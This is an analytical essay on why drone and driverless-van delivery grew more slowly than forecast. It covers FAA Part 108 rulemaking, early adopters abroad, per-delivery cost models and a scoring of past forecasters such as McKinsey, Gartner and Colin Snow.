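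According to an FAA letter to Congress (2023), a company making paid BVLOS deliveries needed not only a waiver but also an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, a set of rules written for small airlines. Applicants had to go through the full process, and the FAA then exempted them from requirements that made no sense for a drone, such as carrying a two-way radio. Wing received the first certificate in April 2019, UPS had one by that September, and Zipline followed in June 2022. By 2025, only seven drone carriers had certificates, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). Each carrier also needs an environmental review and must meet local planning rules.

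Part 108 is meant to replace these individual permissions with standing ones. In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee to advise on it, which included members from Amazon and Wing. Congress set a deadline of September 2024 for a proposal. Robbins, testifying for AUVSI, said the draft stayed at the Department of Transportation until mid-November 2024 before it reached the White House for review. In June 2025 President Trump set two more deadlines in the White House's *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025).

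| Step | Deadline set by | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule for small drones | 2012 law | August 2014 | June 2016 |
| Safe integration of civil drones | 2012 law | 30 September 2015 | Still incomplete |
| Proposed BVLOS rule | 2024 law | 16 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 |
| Proposed BVLOS rule | 2025 order | 6 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Final BVLOS rule | 2025 order | 1 February 2026 | Missed |
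| Final BVLOS rule | 2024 law | 7 December 2026 | Under review on 3 December 2026 |

Congress required the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, so when the FAA published the proposal nearly 11 months late, the deadline for the final rule also moved back nearly 11 months.

The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. It sorts flights into five categories by how many people live below, and makes the company responsible for safety instead of an individual pilot. Most of the dispute has been about right of way. Crewed aircraft have always had priority over drones, but the proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that are not broadcasting their position, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. DroneXL reports that more than half of roughly 3,100 substantive comments dealt with this change.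 The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to hear more about it.

Some aircraft, such as gliders, have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Beyond Line of Sight* that some drone makers want more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters, while private pilots' groups say drones should be responsible for avoiding collisions. The dispute is largely about who has to buy the equipment, so more successful deliveries will not settle it.

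The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

McKinsey wrote in 2016 that the regulatory challenges "will be overcome in the next ten years", and expected the large car makers' influence to bring this about. When that period ended in September 2026, the challenges for American drones had not formally been overcome, but the forecast was half right in practice because companies were making thousands of deliveries a day under individual permissions. The forecast was more accurate for driverless vans in China, where tens of thousands were already on the road.

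### What happened where permission came early?

If rules were the only brake, volumes should have soared wherever governments released it. Several did so years before the United States.

| Place | Service began | Later volume |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda and Ghana | 2016 and 2019 (Zipline) | About 900 drone deliveries a day in all of Africa in early 2023 |
| Australia | 2019 (Wing, Canberra) | About 1,000 a day in 2023; Wing left in January 2026 |
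| Ireland | 2020 (Manna) | About 250 a day in all of Europe in early 2023 |
| China | 2021 (Meituan) | About 1,100 a day by Meituan in 2026 |
| Dallas-Fort Worth, US | 2025 (Zipline's P2) | At least 4,000 a day by Zipline in late 2026 |

Drone delivery did not grow rapidly in any of the places where it began early. Zipline passed a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, about seven and a half years after it began in Rwanda. It then made more than a million in Dallas-Fort Worth in about ten months of 2026. Roughly eight million people live there, compared with nearly 50 million in Rwanda and Ghana combined.

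Rwanda and Ghana are a poor test of consumer demand, though. Zipline's drones there mostly supplied hospitals and clinics, whose need for blood and vaccines is limited even when regulators let drones fly freely.

Australia is a much better test, because it is rich and suburban and many homes have yards. Early permission clearly helped there. In 2023 Wing's thousand deliveries a day came to about 37 per million Australians. North America had about 400 a day, which would be little more than one per million Americans even if all of them were in the United States, or about a thirtieth of the Australian rate. But Australians receive roughly a billion parcels a year, so after four years of permission drones still made only about one delivery for every 2,700 parcels. Wing then left Australia, where it still had permission to fly, for a country that had not finished its rules.

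Australian permission was never complete, and Wing flew in a handful of suburbs and found no suitable site in Canberra. But a company that expected Australian drone delivery to pay well would hardly have given up the whole country over one city.

Europe also fits badly with the idea that having a general rule is what matters most. The European Union has had common drone rules since the end of 2020, including a way to get BVLOS flights approved. DroneXL lists the EU, China and Japan as places that already had expanded rules while the United States was still debating its own. Yet in early 2023 Europe had 250 deliveries a day, compared with 400 in North America. Manna, the best-known Irish operator, had apparently not made its millionth delivery by May 2026. European operators still need authorisation for their particular kind of flight, so the rules may have been more restrictive in practice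 than they look. We can't tell how much this limited deliveries without knowing how many applications the authorities refused.

In China, Meituan's drones and Neolix's vans both had government permission, but the vans spread much further. A city can allow slow vans on a few streets more easily than an aviation authority can open the airspace above them. This regulatory difference probably doesn't account for most of the gap, though, because a van carries many parcels at once and a drone carries one order.

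### Why did vans in China and medical drones in Africa go ahead?

McKinsey expected the developing world to automate last because wages there are low. But a machine isn't always competing with a person's wage.

When a hospital in rural Rwanda runs out of a blood type, fetching more by road can take hours. The courier's pay matters little compared with the delay, which can kill the patient. Zipline's drones therefore compete on speed, carrying a light product that patients urgently need. Zipline also had an easier job there than in an American suburb because it flew to known hospitals, with few other aircraft nearby. The Rwandan government was both its customer and its regulator, which gave the regulator a strong reason to approve the flights.

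That combination explains why medical drones came first, and it is consistent with McKinsey's point about wages. Nobody in Rwanda used drones to deliver ordinary parcels in large numbers, and low pay for motorcycle couriers is a plausible reason.

The Chinese vans are a bigger problem for McKinsey's argument, because they do carry ordinary parcels and most Chinese drivers earn well below the 10 to 12 euros an hour that Joerss and colleagues took as the threshold. One explanation is official support. Another is volume, since a country that handles more than 500 million parcels a day can fill a van on almost any route. A third is that the vans have a simple job, running between a depot and pick-up stations. The price of the vans matters too.

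Official support was probably necessary, since vans can't use public roads without it. But China also supported drones, so the size of the parcel market and the simplicity of the route fit the evidence better, because they apply to vans and hardly at all to drones. Low wages may still be one reason nobody has hurried to automate loading and unloading, though those steps would be difficult for a machine in any country.

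### American growth without the new rule

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022) called it uncertain when economically viable flights beyond visual line of sight would be possible throughout the national airspace. By 2026, American drones were making several thousand deliveries a day without a final Part 108 rule, so a forecast that volumes would stay tiny until the rule was final would have been wrong.

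Regulation did matter. The FAA had loosened its practice a good deal under the old rules. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) summarises an audit which found that the average time to obtain an air-carrier certificate had fallen from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024 the FAA let several companies fly BVLOS in the same airspace in North Texas for the first time, using a shared system to keep their drones apart. Zipline's deliveries later grew quickly in that region.

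The FAA also granted more waivers. The audit counted 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, and *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the number at more than 1,000 by December 2025. If both counts used the same method, the number rose fivefold in 14 months. Many of these waivers went to police forces and other public bodies, so the increase shows the FAA's willingness to grant waivers but is weak evidence of growth in deliveries.

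The timing is therefore what one would expect if permission had been holding companies back. It also fits the arrival of better drones, since Zipline's P2 made its first customer delivery around the start of 2025, and Walmart was adding stores at the same time. Permission, better drones and more stores were probably all necessary. A forecaster who watched only the date of the final rule would have missed the growth. The number of permissions in actual use would have been a better indicator.

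The industry does not expect the final rule to settle the matter either. Officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it a starting point for commercial scale.

### Was the FAA holding back a technology that was ready?

Bezos told Rose in 2013 that the hardest challenge would be demonstrating to the FAA's standards that the drones were safe. People can cite this to blame either the regulator or the drones for the delay.

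Plenty of evidence suggests that the FAA contributed to the delay. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014) found that the agency had worked with an advisory committee for over nine years without reaching agreement on minimum performance standards. It also found that the agency's drone office had unclear lines of reporting and that regional inspectors lacked clear guidance. In a later audit, GAO found that the FAA still had no guidance clearly explaining to applicants how it reviewed their requests. The fall in certification times also suggests that the FAA was partly responsible, although the first applicants for any new licence tend to wait longest.

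The FAA has completed more than 20 environmental reviews of individual drone delivery proposals, and every one ended in a finding of no significant impact, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. These reviews also look wasteful, but companies sometimes have to cut their daily flights or move a site away from homes during a review, so the reviews themselves may have led to some of those findings.

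The evidence that the drones weren't ready is at least as strong. The 2014 audit found no mature technology that could automatically detect and avoid nearby aircraft, and experts interviewed for the audit called this the most pressing technical problem. Radio links were also unreliable. In 2010 the Navy temporarily lost contact with an uncrewed helicopter, which strayed into restricted airspace around Washington. Many of these examples concern large military aircraft flying much higher than delivery drones, so they overstate the danger from a drone carrying a five-pound package. The basic problem still applied to small drones. Even in 2023 the FAA wrote that no single solution would make drones safe enough and that operators had to combine several.

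Most drone operators with waivers rely on position signals from other aircraft to detect them, but GAO reports that hills block these signals and some aircraft don't send any. It also reports that cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds and that microphones pick up wind and traffic. Adding more sensors makes a drone heavier, and so more dangerous if it hits something.

The best evidence comes from BEYOND, an FAA programme meant to help its partners fly without visual observers, people on the ground who watch the sky for other aircraft. Having to pay someone to stand under the route defeats much of the purpose of using a drone. McNabb reports that the partners made more than 44,000 flights beyond visual line of sight, and fewer than 763, about 2 percent, had no observer. Only one of the eight lead participants achieved such flights at scale. All eight named technological challenges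 and the lack of a traffic management system as major barriers, even though they had an incentive to blame the FAA. However, half also complained that the programme's targets didn't suit their operations.

The FAA describes its approach as "crawl-walk-run", in which a few early flights supply the data that justify more. This is reasonable, because nobody can show that thousands of flights are safe without making thousands of flights. But the agency was bad at using the data. In 2014 the auditors found that it was not collecting and analysing drone safety data effectively. In 2025 they found that it still was not combining data from its offices, and that the data it had were of limited use for writing rules. So the safety evidence was missing partly because the drones were immature and partly because the regulator was slow to gather it.

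On the early reading of Bezos's forecast, Amazon's drone service was due at the end of 2017 and opened 60 months late, in December 2022. The wait for an air-carrier certificate can explain at most the first 32 months, because the FAA dates the start of Amazon's commercial operations under that certificate to August 2020. During the other 28 months, Amazon had the certificate but no public service, and its drones were still crashing in tests. The company needed further approvals in that time, and some may have come late. But the FAA is responsible for the first 32 months only if Amazon had a drone fit for customers in 2017, and the company almost certainly didn't.

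Regulation is a much worse explanation for the errors in volume. If it delayed American delivery machines by five years, and their deliveries would otherwise have doubled every year, it reduced deliveries by a factor of 2^5, or 32. If deliveries would have tripled every year, the factor is 243. McKinsey's 80 percent forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2,000 in the United States. Closing that gap by doubling every year would take 11 years, which is longer than the forecast's ten-year span. Most of the parcels in the forecast were also supposed to travel in driverless vans, which road authorities regulate, not the FAA.

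## Why did automated delivery not become cheap when forecast?

Even with permission to use delivery machines, carriers gain little from them if a person can do the same job for less. In 2016 Joerss and colleagues were confident that machines would be cheaper. They calculated that driverless vans would cut last-mile delivery costs by at least 40 percent, and they expected carriers in rich countries to switch for that reason. Their figures are consistent with each other, but the saving disappears if one or two of their assumptions are slightly wrong.

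### McKinsey's driverless van

Joerss and colleagues assumed that labour cost €20 an hour and that one person could supervise eight to ten driverless vans. Under those assumptions, the vans would save 40 percent or more, but the advantage would disappear if labour cost less than €10 to €12 an hour. The estimates came from a McKinsey tool that had previously been accurate to within 5 percent of clients' real costs. That comparison presumably covered vans with drivers, because no client had a driverless fleet.

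The break-even wage gives a rough idea of what the consultants expected the technology to cost. Suppose one person supervises nine vans and each van makes as many deliveries an hour as a driver would. At a wage of €11, removing the driver saves €11 an hour and supervision costs €1.20. If the company only breaks even, the driverless van must cost about €9.80 an hour more than an ordinary one. At a wage of €20, the saving per hour is then

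20 − 20/9 − 9.80 ≈ €8

That is 40 percent of the driver's wage, which matches the published figure.

In the same calculation, the saving almost disappears if one person can supervise only two vans, because supervision then costs €10 an hour per van. Raising the ratio from nine vans per person to 20 adds only about €1.20 an hour to the saving.

A driverless van that costs €12 an hour, against €20 for a driver, loses its cost advantage if it makes fewer than 60 percent as many deliveries. An Amazon driver takes about four minutes per stop, including the drive from the previous one, and can leave a parcel on the step. A van with lockers has to wait while the customer comes out, finds the right door and takes the parcel. If that adds three minutes to each stop, the van makes about 57 percent as many stops and costs more per delivery than the driver. The delay would be shorter if customers were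 already waiting at the kerb, but the van would still have to come back for those who were out.

Joerss and colleagues calculated that a 40 percent saving would add 15 to 20 percentage points to carriers' profit margins, which were 2 to 5 percent. Carriers would have had a very strong reason to buy a van that saved this much. Carriers in Europe and the United States did not buy one, which suggests that nobody was selling it, although road rules were also an obstacle.

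Driverless vans did spread in China, where they mostly avoid waiting for customers because staff at pick-up stations unload them. Joerss and colleagues had assigned stops with more than about 10 to 15 parcels to human drivers, because workers would have to fill a driverless van's lockers one at a time. They didn't consider driverless vans that deliver to other workers instead of customers.

### How many drones can one person supervise?

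Joerss and colleagues assumed that each supervisor would oversee about eight drones, which was too optimistic for several years. In 2023, McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* reported that most countries still allowed a person to operate only one drone at a time and also required a visual observer. Delivering one package could therefore take two people.

Regulators then allowed ratios far above eight.

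| Company | Drones per pilot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matternet, US | 20 | FAA waiver, 2023 |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | Legal maximum, 2024 |
| Manna, Ireland | Up to 20 | Company claim, 2026 |
| Zipline, US | 100 | Approval the company lists, 2026 |
| Skydio, US (not for deliveries) | 4 | FAA waiver, 2026 |

Matternet, which makes delivery drones, received permission for 20 drones per pilot about two years after applying for only three, according to DroneDJ (2023). But progress was uneven. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026) treated Skydio's four drones per pilot as a breakthrough, because waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight had historically allowed only one. Slides by Zipline (2026) from the same year listed an approval for 100.

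The permitted ratio of drones to pilots is only an upper limit. Zipline has described a control centre near Charlotte, North Carolina, where about a dozen people, mostly remote pilots, monitor distant sites. In late 2026 the company was making at least 4,000 deliveries a day around Dallas. If each flight takes 15 minutes and the service runs 14 hours a day, about 70 drones are in the air on average, so one pilot could legally monitor them all. Zipline surely uses more pilots to cover breaks and busy periods, but the legal ratio no longer limits it.

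Reliable figures for ground robots are much scarcer. Sidewalk-robot developers told Joerss and colleagues that one person could supervise 50 to 100 robots because they are small and slow. The developers were selling these robots, and their claim is still hard to check.

### The labour cost of one delivery

The supervisor's share of the cost of a delivery is

labour cost per delivery = *w* ÷ (*n* × *d*)

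where *w* is the hourly wage, *n* is the number of machines per supervisor and *d* is the number of deliveries each machine makes per hour. The table uses McKinsey's wage of €20 and assumes that a drone makes three deliveries an hour, which allows 20 minutes for loading, the flight and a fresh battery.

| Worker | Deliveries per hour of work | Labour cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of 1 drone | 3 | €6.67 |
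| Supervisor of 8 drones | 24 | €0.83 |
| Supervisor of 20 drones | 60 | €0.33 |
| Supervisor of 100 drones | 300 | €0.07 |
| Van driver, 15 drops an hour | 15 | €1.33 |
| Van driver, 20 drops an hour | 20 | €1.00 |

A supervisor must therefore oversee five to seven drones to match the driver. Remote pilots may also earn more than drivers. Zipline's job advertisement *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot In Command)* offers $39.50 to $48, presumably per hour. If a pilot earns twice as much as a driver, each pilot must oversee 10 to 13 drones.

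Matternet had permission for more than that in 2023. If supervision were the main obstacle, drones should have begun to undercut vans soon afterwards.

### Aircraft, depots and idle time

McKinsey's 2023 cost estimates gave people reason to focus on drone pilots. McKinsey put the direct operating cost of a drone delivery at about $13.50, of which labour was as much as 95 percent. It calculated that the cost would fall to between $1.50 and $2 if one operator ran 20 drones. Those figures imply that the costs other than labour are as little as 70 cents per delivery.

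Manna's costs suggest that McKinsey's estimate is too low. DroneXL (2026), in an analysis of Zipline's finances, reported that Manna has up to 20 drones per operator and spends about $4 per flight, at least twice what McKinsey calculated for the same ratio. Manna may count more kinds of cost, or its operators may usually watch fewer than 20 drones.

The aircraft can cost more than the pilot. According to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Prime Air*, Amazon's drones cost $146,000 each to build in 2022. If a drone lasts three years and makes ten deliveries a day, each delivery has to cover $13 of that building cost. At 30 deliveries a day, that falls to about $4.40. Mass production should make drones much cheaper, but a company needs many orders to justify a large factory.

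Automated delivery can still require staff on the ground, which is easy to overlook. DroneXL noted that some early Zipline deliveries in Texas depended on employees rushing between shops to make sure the drones picked up the orders.

Development is expensive too. Soper and Day reported that Amazon had spent more than $2 billion on its drones by 2022. That is $2,000 per delivery if spread over a million deliveries, or $4 if spread over the 500 million packages that Amazon hopes to deliver by drone in a year. Money already spent shouldn't affect whether Amazon makes the next delivery, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to start a similar programme.

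Most of these costs continue when nobody is ordering. PwC estimated what a drone delivery would cost in 2034 at different levels of use, assuming more than 20 drones per depot, a 16-hour day and one pilot for every 20 drones.

| Typical delivery distance | 25% of capacity used | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | $3.40 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| 20 km | $6.00 | $3.30 | $2.40 | $1.90 |
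| 60 km | $19.00 | $9.80 | $6.70 | $5.20 |

The 20 km row fits a simple formula almost exactly:

cost per delivery ≈ $0.53 + $1.37 ÷ *u*

where *u* is the share of capacity in use. Only the first 53 cents depends on making the delivery. The rest pays for a depot that is ready to make it, so a quiet depot is expensive however good its drones are. PwC's headline forecast of about $2 per delivery in 2034 requires suburban depots to be busy nearly all day, or customers to live much closer.

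Amazon's sites were well short of that in August 2026. Amazon had told the FAA that it planned up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six sites in Florida, and its average site was making roughly 270. If all its sites have similar capacity, they were using about 27 percent of it. PwC's formula gives a cost of $5.60 at that level, even with the cheaper drones PwC expects in 2034. The 1,000 flights may be a generous ceiling for a permit application. If a site can handle fewer than that, Amazon was using a larger share of its capacity.

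### Reported costs and customers' prices

| Date of figure | Drone operator | Cost per delivery | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Amazon | At least $484 | Reported cost of trials |
| 2022, for 2025 | Amazon | $63 | Internal projection |
| 2023 | Typical operator | $13.50 | McKinsey model |
| 2024 | Range across the industry | $6 to $25 | PwC estimate |
| August 2024 | DroneUp | About $30 | Chief executive's statement |
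| January 2026 | Manna | About $4 | Company claim |

The apparent large fall in costs is uncertain because the rows cover different companies and probably different expenses, and the lowest figure comes from a company with an interest in looking cheap. PwC's own estimates also leave future costs uncertain. PwC expected costs to fall by 5 to 10 percent a year. At 10 percent, an operator that spent $6 per delivery in 2024 would spend $2.09 in 2034, but one that spent $25 would still spend $8.72.

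Sources disagree about what the $63 projection from 2022 measures. eMarketer's *Amazon says its drone deliveries will launch later this year* reported it as the cost of a delivery and compared it with $3.47 to $5.50 for Amazon's ordinary deliveries. Molla's *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more* described it as a loss, which would make the cost about $73. Either way, it was a projection and shouldn't be quoted as what Amazon spent in 2025.

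Old cost figures also remain in use. In 2026, eMarketer's *FAQ on drone delivery* concluded that drones still cost more in most situations than ground delivery, which it put at $6 to $10. Its evidence was the $63 projection and DroneUp's $30 figure. It also said that DroneUp "charges" $30, but DroneUp's chief executive had told Axios that $30 was the company's cost per delivery and that it aimed to get below $7.

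The price customers pay is generally a poor guide to cost. Amazon charged Prime members $9.99 for a drone delivery in 2024. By August 2026, according to Rijo, they paid $2.99 for orders under $50 and nothing for larger ones, while other customers paid $4.99. The price of small orders for Prime members had fallen by 70 percent, but that doesn't mean the cost had. Herrera explains that Amazon subsidises its whole delivery system with membership fees and charges to outside sellers (*Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream*, 2026).

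Some early forecasts were far too low, even compared with Manna's $4 per delivery. ARK Invest, an investment firm, predicted that Amazon would deliver a five-pound package by drone for $0.88 and recover its investment after the first year. A $1 drone delivery is still a forecast. Zipline's chief executive has said that a flight might cost $1 "at scale", and Manna projects the same.

### Why the parcel van is so hard to undercut

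McKinsey's 2023 figures show that the cost of a delivery depends heavily on how many orders the vehicle carries. *How Much Would You Pay for Drone Delivery?* (Talking Logistics, 2024), quoting the Wall Street Journal, gives the cost per order as $1.90 for a van carrying 100 orders and $3 for an electric car carrying five. DroneXL gives McKinsey's cost for ground vehicles as $9 to $11, apparently when a vehicle carries a single package. A drone delivery would cost about $1.80 if one operator could oversee 20 aircraft, so even with the progress McKinsey hoped for, drones would cost about the same as a full van.

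Gartner was much more hopeful in 2020. One of its analysts said that drones cost at least 70 percent less to operate than a van service, according to Smart Cities Dive. But a colleague, Bill Ray, said that "the most critical factor" was how many deliveries a van could make on one route. Ray called a van that takes 100 parcels to one tower block "enormously efficient" and thought drones could save money when those parcels were scattered across a city. A residential parcel round lies between those two cases.

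A drone delivery also has to cost less than the carrier saves by taking the parcel off the van, and that saving is less than the van's average cost per parcel. Suppose a van round of 240 parcels costs $400, or $1.67 per parcel, and drones take over a fifth of the parcels. The driver makes fewer stops but still drives down most of the same streets, so the round costs only 10 percent less. The carrier saves $40 on 48 parcels, or 83 cents each, so it would lose nearly a dollar on each drone delivery at $1.80. The average cost of the parcels left on the van would rise to $1.88.

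The 10 percent is an assumption, but a study by Rand, a research institute, suggests the same conclusion. Rand used UPS data from Minneapolis in 2017 to model a mixed fleet of trucks and drones. Smart Cities Dive reports that drones would have made roughly 20 percent of the deliveries and cut fuel use by only 5.7 percent. The mixed fleet would have needed 13 fewer trucks, so the savings in drivers' wages could have been larger.

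Joerss and colleagues understood drop density well. They estimated that drone delivery in rural areas would cost about 10 percent more than ordinary delivery. They expected driverless vans, not drones, to carry the cheapest parcels, because vans could keep the drop density of a normal delivery round. The vans did not arrive outside China, and no other machine could do that work at a competitive cost.

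### From parcels to lunch

Drones found customers in instant delivery, where companies can't combine enough orders to fill a van. At $4 per delivery, a drone costs more than a parcel van but less than New York's app couriers, who cost the apps nearly $8 per delivery.

Joerss and colleagues had expected bicycle couriers to serve this market. That was reasonable in a city centre, since a bicycle is cheap and about as fast as a car over short distances. They thought instant delivery would cost too much beyond roughly 5 to 10 km and would stay concentrated in large metropolitan areas. Zipline's P2 drone reaches about 16 km, flies over traffic and works best among houses with yards, so it suits the suburbs where a bicycle is least useful.

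The consultants predicted where drones would deliver more accurately than what they would carry. They classed every town with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants as rural, and by their count about 75 percent of American recipients lived in such towns, many of which must be suburbs. They expected drones to deliver there, but to carry same-day parcels from distant warehouses rather than burritos from a nearby restaurant.

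Joerss and colleagues also doubted that people would pay for faster delivery. Hardly anyone in their survey chose instant delivery, and only about 15 percent of Americans would pay more than a dollar extra for same-day delivery. But restaurants also pay for meal delivery. McKinsey later noted that they give the apps 10 to 30 percent of each order. On a $30 order that is $3 to $9, which would often cover Manna's cost, although the apps have other expenses. Joerss and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that subsidies could be a "major game changer" and might take instant delivery well beyond their predictions.

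Faster delivery may also create new orders. Zipline says its median order in October 2026 arrived 19 minutes after checkout, compared with 30 minutes or more by road. Dina reports that delivery sales at a group of its longest-standing restaurant partners rose 26 percent between March and October, and that Zipline orders made up 80 percent of the increase. Other delivery sales at those restaurants also grew, by about 5 percent of the original total, so the drones seem to have mostly added orders rather than taken them from couriers. These are the company's own figures for partners it selected, and newer partners may see a smaller effect.

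Retailers disagree about how much demand there is for ultra-fast delivery. FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* (2026) describes a move away from it among retailers who think its cost is unsustainable and wonder whether customers expect it.

### The courier's price can change too

Joerss and colleagues expected crowdsourced couriers, who sign up through an app and take individual jobs, to play only a minor role because of poor reliability, shortages at busy times and legal trouble over self-employment. Some of that trouble came, but the apps grew anyway. According to Herrera, even Amazon relies on on-demand drivers with their own cars for fast deliveries, because they can complete scattered orders more easily than its vans can.

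These couriers are difficult to compete with because an app that pays only for completed deliveries leaves them to bear the cost of waiting and supply the vehicle. A drone company pays for its aircraft and depot whether or not anyone orders. At PwC's 2034 prices, a suburban drone costs $6 per delivery when a quarter of its capacity is in use and $1.90 when it is fully used. A courier who accepts $5 per job costs the app $5 in both cases, so the drone is cheaper only once it has enough orders.

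Laws can quickly reduce the courier's cost advantage. New York's minimum pay rate removes part of it by making the apps pay for waiting time. Herrera reports that the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also supports a bill that would force Amazon and other companies to employ their delivery drivers directly instead of using subcontractors. DroneXL expects human delivery to keep getting more expensive as wages rise and traffic worsens. That is plausible for wages, but in May 2026 Amazon also began delivering groceries within 30 minutes from small depots in American cities, for $3.99 to Prime members. That service competes on speed with Amazon's own drones.

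A forecast of cheap automation is therefore a forecast of two prices, and ARK Invest's 88 cents covered only one of them.

### Are costs now falling with volume?

Zipline's first site in Dallas took ten weeks to reach 100 deliveries a day, while newer ones take two days, according to DroneXL. A site that grows this fast spends little time at the low volumes where PwC's table shows high costs.

Amazon's volume has also grown, to nearly 6,000 drone flights a day in November 2026. If it still had 11 sites, that would be about 545 flights per site, double the August estimate. By PwC's formula, the cost per delivery would fall from $5.60 to about $3. The actual fall is probably smaller because Amazon was opening new sites, which start with few flights.

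Larger fleets should also make the aircraft cheaper. Dina reports that Zipline's factory near San Francisco can build up to 20,000 drones a year, and that Uber aims for a million deliveries a day with Zipline by 2029. At 30 deliveries per drone per day, that would take about 33,000 drones, or less than two years of the factory's maximum output, so manufacturing capacity is unlikely to stop them from reaching that target.

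The most direct evidence comes from Manna, which claims to make a profit on each delivery. DroneXL points out that Manna has raised only $64 million, far less than its main rivals. With so little capital, it can't subsidise customers for long. But the claimed profit may exclude development and head-office costs, and Manna's delivery volume is still small.

Rapid growth doesn't prove that a service pays for itself, because investors can cover its losses. Zipline raised $1.5 billion in November 2026. If it had lost $10 on each of its first million deliveries in Dallas that year, the total would have been less than 1 percent of the new money. DroneXL called consumer drone delivery "a venture-subsidized experiment" in January, and *Delivery Drone Services Are Taking Off, But Major Challenges Still Exist* (Mogg, 2026) still listed economic viability among the industry's open questions in late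 November. Investors valued Zipline at almost three times as much in November as in January, so they evidently expect costs to keep falling, but that expectation is also a forecast.

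## Who forecast better, and why did most errors run the same way?

Some forecasters doubted early on that drone delivery would soon pay for itself, and for several years they were right. They mostly used information the optimists also had.

### Sceptics who were right for a while

In February 2017, Gartner (2017) predicted that delivery drones "will not be a major factor for several years" and would make up less than 1 percent of the commercial drone market by 2020. Its analyst Gerald Van Hoy cited the time a drone spends flying home after each delivery. Gartner also saw no proof that a single delivery to a single customer could pay for the drone and its operating costs.

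Gartner didn't specify whether it meant 1 percent of drones or of money, but if it meant drones, the forecast held easily. Drones made fewer than 490,000 deliveries worldwide in 2021, and about 450 aircraft could make that many at three a day each. Associated Press' *Where Are The Drones?* cites a government estimate of 110,000 commercial drones in the United States in 2018. Even if all 450 had flown there, they would have been only 0.4 percent of that total. Gartner was less accurate about the first customers. It expected companies to use drones for internal deliveries, but hospitals and clinics came first.

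Gartner soon moved away from this forecast. In 2019 it predicted that manufacturers would ship 24,900 retail delivery drones in 2020. That would have been over 3 percent of commercial drone shipments if the market had kept growing at the 58 percent a year that Gartner expected for 2017. In 2020 it forecast a million delivery drones by 2026, which was probably more than 200 times too high. Drones still flew home empty after each delivery, but Gartner was now forecasting six years ahead instead of three.

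The best-known sceptic is Colin Snow, a drone analyst who ran Skylogic Research. In December 2018, as Bezos's five-year deadline expired, Snow told the Associated Press not to expect "delivery of burritos or diapers in the suburbs". Taken literally, his forecast failed within four months, when Wing began delivering food and pharmacy items in suburban Canberra. Snow was probably talking about the United States, where his forecast held for several more years.

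By 2026 Snow was clearly wrong about the US too. Zipline alone was making thousands of deliveries a day around Dallas. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon flies mainly in suburbs because they have fewer tall buildings, and that the restaurant delivery app DoorDash has launched its own drone service. But Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the US, and its 6,000 daily drone flights carry about 0.03 percent of them. Snow's remark would therefore still have been a good guide for planning a parcel network.

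Snow gave fuller reasons in an interview with McNabb (2018), in *Why Doesn’t Amazon Deliver my Stuff via Drone?* Nobody had shown a credible return on investment, and Snow doubted that a drone could deliver a burrito in a city more cheaply than a bicycle. That argument still looks sound. Snow also thought that each customer would need a standard drop-off spot and that companies would need a constantly updated database of obstacles, which was not probable "at least in the near term". Drones that drop packages or lower them on a line need less from the customer's yard. The Associated Press quotation doesn't include the qualification about the near term, so press reports can omit sceptics' hedges, as they did with Bezos's.

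Snow's larger mistake was about regulation. Snow expected a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight to be at least ten years away, or December 2028 at the earliest. That was probably too pessimistic, since the final rule is already under White House review. The lack of a rule also mattered less than Snow thought, because companies grew under individual permissions.

Two other forecasts from that month did better. Frank Appel, head of DHL's parent company, said drones would remain a niche "over the next couple of years", and they did. His company employed many human couriers, so it had an interest in that forecast. A writer at the trade site DroneDJ predicted that companies like Amazon would not make routine drone deliveries to consumers until 2025. Amazon opened its first sites in late 2022 but did not report thousands of deliveries a day until August 2026, so 2025 is a good guess for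 when deliveries became routine.

Sceptics have an easier job than optimists, so their hit rates are hard to compare. A person who predicted every January from 2014 to 2026 that drones would not carry 1 percent of American parcels that year would have a perfect record. The software engineer Dan Luu, who scored predictions by well-known futurists and a few others, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent and attributes this mostly to very conservative predictions. The DroneDJ forecast deserves more credit because it could have proved either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

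### What did the crowds expect?

In January 2014, about a month after Bezos's broadcast, George Mason University (2014) launched SciCast, a forecasting platform that combined many people's probability estimates on specific questions. Its users gave slightly more than a 50 percent chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. They were more cautious than Bezos, who had been sure that the drones would work.

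The launch announcement also contains another version of the question, whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone by then. The answer to this version is yes, because Amazon made a drone delivery in Cambridge in December 2016, which *Watch Amazon’s Prime Air Complete Its First Drone Delivery* (Reisinger, 2016) describes. The answer to the first version is probably no, since Amazon had only a free trial. A forecast of 50 percent scores the same either way, so it gave planners little help.

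In 2014 the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds of 20 to 1 that Amazon would deliver most of its inventory by drone by 2020, according to the think tank Brookings. Those odds imply a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. Ladbrokes probably thought the chance was lower, because bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds.

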